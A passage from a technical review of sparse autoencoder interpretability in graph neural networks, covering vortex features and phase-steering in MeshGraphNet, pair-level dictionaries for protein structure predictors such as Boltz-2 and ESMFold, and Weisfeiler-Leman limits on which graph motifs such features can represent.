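The evidence for single features is a set of pictures. Hu and Liu chose three of the ten features with the highest average activation and, at four moments, marked the 100 nodes where each was most active. The three features occupied clearly different parts of the mesh. Their paper describes the dictionary as a vocabulary that includes boundary-layer separation, wall effects and wake vortices, but it doesn't score any single feature against these labels.

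The only quantitative test covers the top features as a group. Hu and Liu took the 10% of nodes with the highest vorticity at each time step and checked how well the nodes with the largest totals matched them. One baseline used the length of each node's raw embedding, and another used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most.

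| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, ranked by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE, ranked by average activation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE, ranked by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Length of the embedding | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random nodes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The dictionary's lead is small. Embedding length alone reaches an F1 of 0.55, so most of the match seems to arise because embeddings are longer where the fluid spins. Hu and Liu write that even the entropy ranking beats all the baselines, but it scores the same as embedding length. The comparison with PCA is also uneven, because they used one principal component for every eight SAE features. With the 50 features used in another of their analyses, PCA would get six components.

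Scoring each feature separately, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for cyclones, would show whether any of them tracks vortices. But a match with vorticity can be easy to find. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) trained an SAE on Walrus, a large transformer that simulates many kinds of physical system, and compared each feature's total activation over time with enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole flow. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of the 22,528 features passed the significance threshold. Some features marked similar regions in two simulations early on, but the similarity faded as the flows developed.

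Hu and Liu set their threshold by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which makes the test too lenient. Enstrophy changes gradually, so any feature that drifts up or down during a simulation can correlate with it. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used a stricter control on small networks that each learn the solution of one physical equation. They compared the SAE features with those from untrained networks and from networks trained on other equations. The best feature exceeded the 95th percentile of these controls for only 13 of 25 physical quantities. For the heat equation, whose solution is very smooth, it did so for none of the three quantities. Hu and Liu have no such control, so some of the match between their features and the flow could also occur in an untrained network.

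### Phase drift

Suppose real vortices leave the cylinder in a cycle of 24 time steps, or frames, and a network predicts the same vortices with a cycle of 25. At first the two flows look identical. After 300 frames, the real flow has completed 12.5 cycles and the predicted one 12, so the prediction is half a cycle behind. This error, called phase drift, leaves each vortex with the right shape but in the wrong place.

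Standard error measures penalise phase drift heavily. For a pure sine wave, a prediction half a cycle late has four times the mean squared error of a prediction with no oscillation. Drift can also make predictions useless for controlling a flow. Hu and colleagues describe this problem in a network that monitors the flow around a turbine blade and falls tens of time steps behind the sensors. Retraining could help, but it is slow and the drift may return, so they tried to correct the timing by changing the trained network's activations.

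### Why scaling and clamping fail

Steering with a feature usually means multiplying its activation by a constant, adding a constant to it, or clamping it to a fixed value, none of which can shift an oscillation in time.

Take a signal with a 24-frame cycle, so that each frame advances it by 15°. The signal at frame $t$ is $\cos(15°t)$, and the target is the same wave eight frames ahead, $\cos(15°t + 120°)$. If we multiply the signal by $c$, the mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the target, is

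$$c^2 - 2c\cos 120° + 1 = c^2 + c + 1$$

Leaving the signal unchanged ($c = 1$) gives an error of 3. Doubling it gives 7, and halving it gives 1.75. The best nonnegative factor is 0, which removes the oscillation and gives an error of 1. Adding a constant increases the error because both waves average to zero. Clamping replaces the wave with a flat line.

A single value doesn't specify a position in the cycle. A cosine equals 0.5 at 60°, when it is falling, and at 300°, when it is rising. These two cases need different corrections, but a rule that depends only on the current value gives the same correction for both.

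### Rotating a pair of features

A second feature that runs a quarter of a cycle behind the first resolves this ambiguity. Let the two features be $a = \cos(15°t)$ and $b = \sin(15°t)$. Plotted against each other, they go round a circle once per cycle, and the angle gives the position in the cycle. To move the oscillation ahead by an angle $\phi$, rotate the point:

$$a' = a\cos\phi - b\sin\phi, \qquad b' = a\sin\phi + b\cos\phi$$

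At frame 2 the angle is 30°, so $a = 0.87$ and $b = 0.50$. A shift of eight frames is a rotation by 120°, which gives $a' = -0.87$ and $b' = 0.50$. These are the values the two features would have reached at frame 10. The rotation changes the timing but not the size, since $a^2 + b^2$ is still 1.

In the network, each feature is a pattern over the whole mesh instead of a single number, so the full procedure has more steps:

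1. Run MeshGraphNet until the shedding is regular, then encode the final node embeddings for a window of about 120 frames.
2. Average each feature over all nodes to get one time series. Apply a Hilbert transform, which delays every oscillation by a quarter of a cycle. The original and delayed values together give the feature's angle at each frame.
3. Find pairs of features that oscillate strongly, at nearly the same frequency and about a quarter of a cycle apart. Rank the pairs by how steady this difference is, how strong the oscillations are, how much the features affect the reconstruction, and how well their locations on the mesh match. Keep between four and eight pairs.
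4. Subtract each feature's average over time and use a singular value decomposition to write the rest as eight fixed spatial patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient that changes over time.
5. Rotate the matching coefficients of the two features by an angle $\Delta\phi(t)$.
6. Rebuild the features, decode them into embeddings, and let MeshGraphNet's decoder turn these into velocities.

The angle can vary over the window:

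$$\Delta\phi(t) = \alpha t + \beta + \text{six slow cosine waves}$$

The constant $\beta$ corrects a fixed delay, and $\alpha t$ corrects a delay that grows steadily because the predicted cycle is too long or too short. The cosines allow for slower, less regular changes. Each pair therefore has only eight adjustable numbers. Gradient descent adjusts them to bring the velocities close to the target, with penalties for abrupt changes of angle and for large changes to the embeddings. The weights of MeshGraphNet and the SAE don't change.

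The method is exact for the example above, but the two oscillations in a real pair can differ in size, in which case they trace an ellipse instead of a circle. A rotation turns the whole ellipse, although Hu and colleagues show such an ellipse and describe the rotation as moving the oscillation along it. For $a = 2\cos(15°t)$ and $b = \sin(15°t)$, a quarter-cycle rotation makes the first feature half the correct size and the second twice the correct size. Dividing each feature by its amplitude before the rotation would prevent this.

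The signs of the spatial patterns could also cause a problem, because a singular value decomposition doesn't fix them. Reversing the sign of one coefficient in a pair turns an advance into a delay. All eight patterns in a pair share one angle, so if the signs are inconsistent, no angle can advance them all. Hu and colleagues don't mention aligning the signs.

### Sparse features, principal components and raw embeddings

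To test whether the dictionary helped, Hu and colleagues applied the same rotation method to SAE features, principal components and the 128 numbers of the raw embedding. They also tried scaling, shifting and clamping ten SAE features, using constants chosen by optimisation.

The target was MeshGraphNet's own prediction shifted by eight frames, about a third of a shedding cycle. The experiment therefore tested whether the method can produce a chosen delay or advance, not whether it can correct real drift away from a simulation or sensor data. Simply reading the network's output eight frames earlier or later would also produce this target. A drift that varied over time would be a harder and more realistic test.

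The table gives the reduction in the squared error of the velocity along the channel, for the whole mesh and for the wake. The third column is the root-mean-square error divided by the root mean square of the target, and the last is the correlation with the target velocities.

| Method | Error removed | Error removed in wake | Relative error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, SAE features | 26.1% | 35.0% | 0.993 | 0.468 |
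| Rotation, principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% | 1.058 | 0.367 |
| Rotation, raw embedding | 4.1% | 7.5% | 1.131 | 0.359 |
| Adding a constant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.154 | 0.338 |
| Scaling | −118.6% | −81.4% | 1.707 | 0.133 |
| Clamping | −494.1% | −149.6% | 2.814 | 0.056 |

SAE features did best on every measure, but nearly three quarters of the error remained. The original prediction had a relative error of 1.154, as the row for adding a constant shows, so steering with principal components or raw embeddings also brought it closer to the target. Hu and colleagues say that only the SAE did this, because they take a relative error below 1 to mean an improvement on the original. A prediction of zero everywhere would score 1, and even the best steered flow did only slightly better.

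Each method's final score comes from the best of 15 settings, chosen on the same simulation used for scoring, which inflates the results. This selection doesn't explain the SAE's lead, because the SAE's worst setting removed 21.3% of the error, compared with 16.0% for the best principal components setting.

The scaling result of −118.6% is harder to accept, because a factor of 1 leaves the flow unchanged and scores 0%. A successful search for the factor that minimises the error would score at least that, so the optimisation must have failed or had a different objective. Scaling can't shift an oscillation, as the sine wave example showed, but we can learn little about scaling itself from the size of this failure.

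Hu and colleagues attribute the SAE's advantage to sparsity. A principal component usually covers much of the flow, so rotating it also disturbs regions unrelated to the vortices, while an SAE feature is active in a smaller area. Patil and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed single features or components from a middle-to-late layer of their networks. 80% of the effect fell within 15% of the domain for SAE features and within 39% for principal components. But removing other SAE features that had an equally large overall effect, and did not match the physical quantity in question, produced effects that were just as concentrated. Sparse features may therefore be convenient for local edits whether or not they represent anything recognisable.

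The method for choosing pairs may also favour the SAE, because it averages each feature over all nodes before looking for oscillations. A principal component can be positive in clockwise vortices and negative in anticlockwise ones. These values would largely cancel in the average, hiding the oscillation. SAE activations are never negative, so they can't cancel this way. Choosing pairs from the spatial patterns instead of the averages would test this explanation.

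### A handle or a concept

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish between two claims that are often conflated in steering experiments. A direction is a "control handle" if changing it reliably changes the output. The claim that the direction is a concept the network uses is stronger and needs further evidence, such as the direction having the same effect on new kinds of input and fitting in with the network's other computations.

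Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, calculated the average difference between Walrus's activations for flows with and without vortices. Adding this difference to the activations created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. A similar difference, calculated from simulations sampled at different frame rates, made a vortex form earlier or later. A fixed change to the activations can therefore affect timing when the network continues the simulation from its altered output, though it can't shift a regular oscillation as Hu and colleagues needed.

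These directions can clearly be used to steer Walrus's output. But in one test, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern, whereas removing a vortex should have flattened it. Adding the direction to a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, produced spirals. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a physically valid vortex or only makes its output look like one.

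The evidence from MeshGraphNet is weaker still, because the intervention comes after all nine rounds of message passing. According to the equations in the paper, the method edits the stored embeddings for the whole window and then decodes them. The decoder treats each node separately, so a change at one node can't affect its neighbours, and the changed velocities don't influence later frames. The paper also calls the procedure a rollout, but it doesn't explain how the edited output would feed back into the embeddings when the method needs the whole window in advance. The result mainly shows that the decoder converts these features into oscillating velocities, and it can't show that message passing uses them to predict when the next vortex will form.

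The optimisation may also inflate an intervention's effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied interventions on language models that copy part of an activation vector from one input to another. When training selects which part to copy, copying that part can change the output more than copying the whole vector, because the rest of the vector would have partly cancelled the effect. A large effect may therefore come from the training objective rather than from how the network normally works. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned intervention with copying the whole vector, which involves no training.

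A similar comparison would be easy here. Copying every embedding from eight frames later or earlier, depending on the target, would reproduce the target exactly. Copying only the selected SAE features, then only the selected principal components, would show how much of the oscillation each set contains. Unlike the rotation, this test wouldn't depend on equal amplitudes, consistent signs or a successful optimisation.

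It is unknown how far the steering result generalises. Hu and colleagues tested one trained network on one simulation from one dataset, with a single window and a single shift. They acknowledge that the method suits flows with one dominant frequency and may fail in turbulence. They also report only one trained dictionary. In Patil and colleagues' networks, feature directions from different random seeds matched barely better than random directions (an average cosine of about 0.27, against 0.255), although features were much more consistent in where and when they were active. A new dictionary for MeshGraphNet might therefore contain different pairs of features that steer the flow equally well.

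## Proteins: features of pairs in structure prediction

MeshGraphNet has embeddings for edges as well as nodes, but Hu and colleagues' dictionary described only the nodes. Dictionaries for relations have so far come mostly from protein structure prediction. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) studied Boltz-2, a co-folding model, which predicts the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Its dictionary uses the vectors Boltz-2 keeps for every pair of residues (amino acids in a protein chain) or atoms.

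Boltz-2 differs from a standard message-passing GNN because its input doesn't specify which residues are neighbours in space, which the model has to predict. It has a vector $z_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of tokens, where a token is a residue or, in a small molecule, an atom. These pair vectors act as edge embeddings of a fully connected graph. The model also has a vector $s_i$ for each token.

### Triangle updates

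In Boltz-2 and related models, an edge gathers vectors from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to, much as a node in message passing gathers vectors from its neighbours. The idea comes from AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They reasoned that pairwise descriptions have to fit a single three-dimensional structure. For example, if residue A is 4 Å (ångströms, tenths of a nanometre) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 Å apart.

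The main operation is triangle multiplication. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, write it in simplified form as

$$\text{TriMul}(z)_{ij} = \sum_k (W_a z_{ik}) \odot (W_b z_{jk})$$

where $W_a$ and $W_b$ are learned matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model adds the result to $z_{ij}$.

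Suppose there are three residues, A, B and C, and each pair vector has two numbers, one for evidence that the residues are close and one for evidence that they are far apart. The model has $z_{AB} = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $z_{CB} = (0.8, 0.2)$ but has no evidence yet about A and C, so $z_{AC}$ and $z_{CA}$ are (0, 0). If both matrices leave vectors unchanged, the only nonzero term in the sum is the one through B, (0.9 × 0.8, 0.1 × 0.2) = (0.72, 0.02). This is evidence that A and C are close, because both are close to B. With other matrices, the product could combine "A is far from B" with "C is close to B", which implies that A is far from C.

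A second version of the update uses the edges in the opposite direction, $z_{ki}$ and $z_{kj}$. AlphaFold 2 also has triangle attention, which weights the third residues by learned scores. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues removed triangle attention from a model based on Boltz-1, Boltz-2's predecessor, and matched the original's accuracy with 34% less training compute.

It's less clear how the updates make distances consistent. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) used probes to read distances from the pair vectors at each of the 48 layers of OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2. Violations of the triangle inequality rose and fell twice across the layers instead of declining steadily. Part of this pattern may come from the probes, because shuffling their errors among pairs at similar distances gave a similar rise and fall, though with more violations overall.

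### The cost of pairs

A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 ordered pairs, counting each residue with itself, and one of 600 has 360,000. The computation for triangle updates grows even faster, since each pair needs a sum over all choices of a third residue, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues report that Boltz-1 takes over 15 minutes on one A100 processor for a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

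Each protein has so many pairs that a dictionary's training data can be plentiful but lack variety. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on both the residue vectors and the pair vectors of ESMFold, another structure predictor. Their residue data contained 95 million vectors from 500,000 proteins, or about 190 per protein. Keeping every pair from those proteins would have given at least 18 billion vectors. They used 4.8 million pairs from only 967 proteins, so the pair dictionaries were trained on far fewer kinds of protein.

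The choice of training pairs also matters, because a residue touches only a handful of others, however long the protein is. If each touches eight, about 8% of pairs are in contact in a protein of 100 residues, but under 2% in one of 500. Uniform sampling would therefore select mostly distant pairs, and a dictionary could reduce its error more by describing those than by describing contacts.

### PairSAE compresses pairs into tokens

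PairSAE avoids the quadratic growth by giving features to tokens instead of pairs. For each complex, Migliorini and colleagues arrange the pair vectors in an $N \times N$ table and apply a singular value decomposition to its rows. This summarises each token's row in 64 numbers. They do the same for the columns, then join both summaries to the token's own vector of 384 numbers. The encoder turns the resulting 512 numbers into activations $h_i$ for 16,384 features, using BatchTopK. The decoder rebuilds both kinds of vector:

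$$\hat{s}_i = D^s h_i + b^s, \qquad \hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b^z$$

Training sums the reconstruction errors from three nested portions of the dictionary, so the earliest features have to be useful without the rest. To save time, it compares each token with only one partner per step.

The formula for $\hat{z}_{ij}$ is a serious restriction, because it adds something about token $i$ to something about token $j$ and has no term for the two together. Suppose residues 1 and 2 are on one strand of a protein and 3 and 4 are on another, with 1 paired to 4 and 2 paired to 3. Let one number in the pair vector be 1 for paired residues and 0 otherwise. Whatever the features are, the decoder's output satisfies

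$$\hat{z}_{14} + \hat{z}_{23} = \hat{z}_{13} + \hat{z}_{24}$$

The true values add up to 2 on the left and 0 on the right. At best, the decoder can return 0.5 for all four pairs, which loses the information about what is paired with what. Migliorini and colleagues don't report the reconstruction error, so we can't tell how much of Boltz-2's pair vectors this leaves out.

The row and column summaries may also be hard to use, because a singular value decomposition runs separately on each complex. The fifth number for one complex needn't mean the same as the fifth for another, and its sign is arbitrary. The paper describes no step to align the numbers across complexes. Training the same dictionary on token vectors alone would show whether the pairs contribute anything to the features.

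### Scores against known annotations

Migliorini and colleagues trained one dictionary at layer 33 and another at layer 64, both on the third pass through the network. They compared the features with residue annotations from UniProt, a protein database. For each annotation, they chose the best feature and threshold on one set of complexes and calculated F1 on 5,120 others.

For example, one feature marks residues in parts of a protein that cross a cell membrane (F1 of 0.58), another marks cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.79), and a third marks protease active sites that two copies of a protein share (0.93). All three label single residues, even when the property depends on a relation between residues. The disulfide feature doesn't show which cysteines are bonded to each other. The paper reports no feature for a contact or an interface between two particular tokens.

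At layer 33, 29.1% of the annotations had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, and at layer 64, 24.0% did. The baseline, neurons from the last layer of the protein language model ESM-2, reached 0.8%. With a looser score that measures recall by complex instead of by token, the figures were 53.2% at layer 33, 49.6% at layer 64 and 19.7% for the baseline. This comparison changes the model, the type of unit and the number of candidates at once, so it can't show that the dictionary or the pair vectors caused the improvement. Boltz-2's own neurons would be a better baseline.

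Some features may simply detect an amino acid. Only cysteines form disulfide bonds, so a feature that activates on every cysteine could score well as a detector of those bonds. In ESMFold, Liu and colleagues found a feature that detected glycosylation sites, where sugars attach, with an AUROC of 0.950. When they compared only residues of the same amino acid, the AUROC fell to 0.563. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that amino-acid features were the most reproducible. The best feature for an amino acid recurred across three training runs 56% of the time, compared with about 15% for secondary structure and for functional annotations. Migliorini and colleagues do not report comparing residues of the same amino acid or testing whether features recur across training runs.

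On the other hand, missing annotations can make good features look worse. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, trained probes for helices on Boltz-1's token vectors. The probes' F1 was 0.85 with complete labels but 0.41 with UniProt's curated ones. About 90% of the apparent false positives were helices missing from UniProt's labels.

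Migliorini and colleagues also used the features to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how strongly a small molecule binds. They took each feature's maximum activation over the complex and fitted a sparse linear regression to 980 complexes. On a separate benchmark, the regression explained 53% of the variance with 291 features from layer 64, and 37% with 237 features from layer 33. Most of the influential features were active on the small molecule, where the researchers had few labels for interpreting them. One layer-33 feature tended to activate when predicted binding was weak. In the examples shown, Boltz-2 had placed the molecule away from the protein, so the feature might reflect failed docking instead of weak binding.

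The regression predicts the model's output rather than measured binding, and it isn't compared with a simple baseline such as molecule size. It also doesn't show that Boltz-2 uses the features. *Boltz-2* describes an affinity module that takes the pair vectors and predicted coordinates as input, so editing the pair vectors and rerunning that module would test this directly.

PairSAE has no causal tests, neither ablation nor steering, and no control with an untrained network or dictionary. By contrast, *RumiFold* (2026) labels a feature only if it predicts an annotation better than an untrained dictionary does. By that rule, 13.7% of the features of one of its models got a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. Another useful check is to feed the reconstruction back into the model, as *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did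 with ESM-2 embeddings and ESMFold. ESMFold still predicted structures reasonably well with only 8 to 32 active features.

### A dictionary with features on pairs

Liu and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on the 128-dimensional pair vectors at each of five depths in ESMFold. Each dictionary has 4,096 features, with 16 active per pair. These dictionaries are fully edge-level because each pair of residues has its own activations.

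The trunk is the part of ESMFold that computes the fold, and ESM-2 supplies ESMFold's input. To measure what the trunk adds, they trained probes on ESM-2 embeddings, then added dictionary features from the trunk. For relations between residues, the probe received both residues' embeddings and their entry-by-entry product. The table gives the AUROC on new proteins.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With dictionary features |
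|---|---|---|
| Two residues in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Strands parallel or antiparallel | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Residue binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Residue in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Residue buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Shuffling the dictionary features changed the score by at most 0.010, so the gains for relations are real and those for single residues are mostly negligible. Strand direction is the more informative of the two relations because distance alone scored only 0.511 on it. Contact depends largely on distance, which the pair vectors in structure predictors are trained to encode. ESM-2's attention maps, which also have values for each pair, would have been a stronger baseline for both relations.

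The dictionary seems to lose little of this information. A probe on its features explained 69% of the variance in distance at the last block, compared with 67% for the raw pair vectors.

A language model named the pair features from summaries of the pairs that activated them. To test the names, Liu and colleagues grouped features by label and trained a probe on each group at the middle block. Probes on features labelled as strands detected strand pairing with an AUROC of 0.938 and contacts within a helix with 0.839. Probes on features labelled as helices scored 0.737 on strand pairing and 0.989 on helix contacts. Random groups of the same size scored about 0.67 on both. The names are therefore informative for groups of features, but the paper gives no comparable scores for single pair features.

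The language model classed 91% of the pair features as geometric. Asking it a different question about the same summaries didn't lower that share. However, the summaries consist largely of distances, positions and secondary structure, which could bias the names towards geometry regardless of the question.

### Changing pairs and changing tokens

Liu and colleagues also tested their features causally. They used gradients to find features that seemed to influence others in a later block, then ablated the earlier feature at every pair where it was active. This changed the later feature 1.64 times as much, and ESMFold's predicted distances 1.81 times as much, as a control edit of the same size and the same alignment with the later feature. The features evidently affect the computation, but the paper doesn't report whether removing a strand-pairing feature separates the strands, and it has no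 control with an untrained ESMFold.

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific evidence without using a dictionary. It identifies a direction in the pair vectors of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 that predicts distance. When the researchers moved selected pair vectors along this direction, two parts of a chain came together and formed hairpins, in which neighbouring strands pair up. They also copied pair vectors from one protein into another to create contacts between distant parts of the chain. This worked in 46–73% of cases, compared with 6–9% for random changes of equal size.

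Token vectors gave a different result. In Boltz-1, Jedryszek and colleagues found a token direction that identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it at any of 13 layers raised the share of strand residues by at most 0.003. Adding a helix direction at the last layer raised the share of helix residues by 0.039. The researchers suspect that the pair vectors store how strands pair. In this part of Boltz-1, pair vectors influence token vectors but not the reverse, so editing a token vector can't change them.

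PairSAE's decoder connects tokens to pairs, but not selectively. Raising a feature at residue 5 adds the same vector to $z_{5j}$ for every $j$. This might move residue 5 closer to the whole protein, but couldn't single out residue 200 as its partner. Raising features at both residues 5 and 200 would change the pair between them most, but still affect every other pair involving either one.

### Partners and direction

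Suppose a protein has four cysteines that form two disulfide bonds. The cysteines can pair in three ways. A node-level feature for "bonded cysteine" is active at the same four residues in all three, while an edge-level feature for "disulfide bond" is active at different pairs in each. The edge-level feature can represent a bond between cysteines hundreds of residues apart in the chain, because every pair of residues has its own vector. A node's embedding could also store its partner's position, but a node-level dictionary might then need a separate feature for every possible partner.

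Edge-level features can also represent direction, because $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ are different vectors. PairSAE can partly do this too, since its separate row and column matrices can represent which of two residues comes first in the chain. Whether dictionary features use direction is still an open question. Distance, contact and whether two strands are parallel are all the same in both directions. Khire and colleagues gave their probes both vectors together, and Lu and colleagues changed both in the same way. Hydrogen bonds between strands would be a good test, because one residue donates the hydrogen and the other accepts it. A directional feature would be active for the pair in only one order.

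## Which patterns the features can and cannot recover

Few of the features that researchers have found in GNNs represent a definite arrangement of nodes and edges larger than a hydrogen bond, which joins just two residues. The table lists the main patterns from the experiments.

| Pattern | Network | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles of 3–6 nodes | Small GNNs | Nodes and pooled graphs (probes, no dictionary) | Exact labels, but some directions nearly coincide |
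| Elements and functional groups | SynFlowNet | Pooled graphs | Strong for each feature's top 30 molecules; no dictionary from an untrained network |
| Composition | MEGNet | Averages over atoms | Weak: decision trees on 40 materials, no controls |
| Tropical cyclones | GraphCast | Nodes | F1 of 0.48, similar results in new runs, and steering changes storms |
| Vortices | MeshGraphNet | Nodes | Weak: F1 of 0.60 for a group of features, 0.55 for embedding length |
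| Contacts and strand direction | ESMFold | Pairs of residues | AUROC above 0.95 on new proteins; ablation changes predicted distances |

None of these experiments clearly demonstrates a dictionary feature for a motif in the strict sense, which is a subgraph, a set of nodes joined by particular edges. The cycles qualify as motifs, but Pertl and colleagues found their directions with probes rather than a dictionary. Functional groups are also subgraphs, but SynFlowNet's clearest features each responded to a single element, which is an attribute of one atom. Composition doesn't depend on edges. Cyclones and vortices are regions where attributes such as pressure or velocity take unusual values, and the mesh doesn't change with the weather or the flow. A contact is a link that ESMFold has to predict, not part of an input graph.

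This is partly because most of the researchers were looking for something else. But there are also mathematical limits on what a GNN's embeddings can contain and on what a dictionary can extract from them.

### The colouring test

The Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) test, from 1968, is a procedure for telling graphs apart. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its attributes. In each round, every node gets a new colour, and two nodes get the same one if and only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same collection of colours, counting repeats. If the graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

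A round of message passing updates a node's vector using only that vector and the collection of its neighbours' vectors, just as a round of the Weisfeiler-Leman test updates a node's colour using only that colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes with the same colour after $k$ rounds therefore also have the same embedding. Xu and colleagues proved that message passing can't distinguish two graphs if the test can't. A network with enough layers can match the test if its layers and its pooling step give different outputs for different collections of vectors.

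Colour refinement cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles when all the nodes have the same attributes. Every node has two neighbours of its own colour, so all twelve nodes change to the same new colour in each round. Likewise, if each node in a graph neural network starts at 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own, every node in both graphs goes to 3, then 9, then 27. Pooling gives the same result for both graphs, since each has six nodes with the same value.

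An SAE computes a node's feature activations from that node's embedding alone. All twelve nodes have the same embedding, so every feature has the same activation at all of them. No dictionary, however large or well trained, can have a feature that is active in the triangles and inactive in the ring. A nonlinear probe on the embeddings could not distinguish the triangles from the ring either.

The same thing happens with real molecules such as decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. In each, two carbons have three carbon neighbours, four are next to one of those two, and four are farther away. The colouring divides the carbons of both molecules into these three groups and no further. If the attributes cover only elements, bond types and hydrogen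 counts, no feature can detect six-membered rings correctly in both.

### Trees instead of subgraphs

A node's embedding can describe only an unfolding tree, which has the node as its root, the node's neighbours as the root's children, their neighbours as the next level, and so on. Each time a node reappears, the tree includes a new copy of it. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) explains that a node's colour after $k$ rounds corresponds exactly to its tree of depth $k$. *Weisfeiler-Lehman goes Dynamic* (2022) extends this equivalence to graphs with attributes and graphs that change over time.

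| Depth | Triangle A, B, C | Ring 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | B, C | 2, 6 |
| 2 | A, C, A, B | 1, 3, 1, 5 |

The node names are only for the reader. Without them, both trees branch in two at every step. The triangle exists because the C at depth 1 and the C at depth 2 are the same node, which the unnamed tree doesn't show.

*A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (2022) describes the same limit through covers. A six-node ring covers a triangle by wrapping around it twice, and the Weisfeiler-Leman test gives a graph and its cover the same node colours. The test can therefore tell a single triangle from the ring only by their number of nodes. Sum pooling preserves that difference and mean pooling loses it, but neither helps a node-level dictionary tell the two graphs apart.

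Attributes help if they make the trees differ. Suppose the two triangles each have one nitrogen and two carbons, and the ring has two nitrogens on opposite sides. Every nitrogen then has two carbon neighbours, and every carbon has one nitrogen and one carbon neighbour, so the graphs still look the same. If the ring's two nitrogens are next to each other, one round is enough to distinguish the graphs.

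*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to graphs with edge attributes, so bond lengths alone may not help either. If every bond has length 1, the edges of the ring and the triangles are all alike. Networks such as SchNet and MEGNet also link atoms that are close but not bonded. Each atom in a regular hexagon then has neighbours at distances 1, 1, 1.73, 1.73 and 2, while an atom in an isolated triangle has only two, both at distance 1. The bound hardly matters for GraphCast, because its nodes have their positions as attributes.

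Another option is to add a positional encoding to each node's attributes. This is a set of precomputed numbers that describes the node's place in the graph. One such number is the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after three steps, which is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in a six-node ring. A dictionary could then easily contain a triangle feature, but that feature might only copy the input.

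### Counting and estimating motifs

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting a pattern. A subgraph count includes every place where the pattern's edges are present, even if there are extra edges between the same nodes. An induced count requires that there be no extra edges. The ring and the triangles show the difference:

| Pattern | Ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 | 2 |
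| Three-node path, extra edges allowed | 6 | 6 |
| Three-node path, no extra edges | 6 | 0 |

Message passing gives identical results for the two graphs, so it can't count either of the patterns whose numbers differ. Chen and colleagues proved that it can't count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. It can, however, count subgraph copies of stars, in which several nodes attach to one centre. The smallest such star is a three-node path, and a node with $d$ neighbours is the centre of $d(d-1)/2$ of these paths.

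Stronger versions of the colouring test give colours to groups of $k$ nodes. A group's first colour depends on how its nodes are linked, so the test can count any pattern of up to $k$ nodes. The computation needed grows quickly with $k$, since a graph of 300 nodes has 27 million ordered triples.

The triangle multiplication in Boltz-2 avoids this limit of ordinary message passing by combining pairs through a third node. If each pair's value is 1 when its two nodes are linked and 0 otherwise, the sum over third nodes is the number of neighbours they share. Two linked nodes share one neighbour in a triangle and none in a six-node ring, so a dictionary trained on pair vectors could have a triangle feature that a node-level dictionary for a message-passing network couldn't.

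These theorems mean that for each pattern, the network fails on *some* pair of graphs, but it can still succeed on others. It can succeed on the cycle task of Pertl and colleagues, for example, because the extra links at each cycle's anchor give it a reference point. When generating graphs, they also rejected any candidate that three rounds of the colouring test couldn't distinguish from an earlier graph with the same labels. They didn't compare graphs with different labels, where a match would matter most because the network would have to give both graphs the same answer. Some networks labelled every test graph correctly, so such matches were probably rare or absent.

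Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, tested how much GNNs can learn about motifs in practice. They use "motif" in a narrower sense, for a subgraph that occurs more often than chance. For each of the eight connected graphs with three or four nodes, they calculate

$$Z = \frac{\text{count} - \text{average count in random graphs}}{\text{standard deviation in random graphs}}$$

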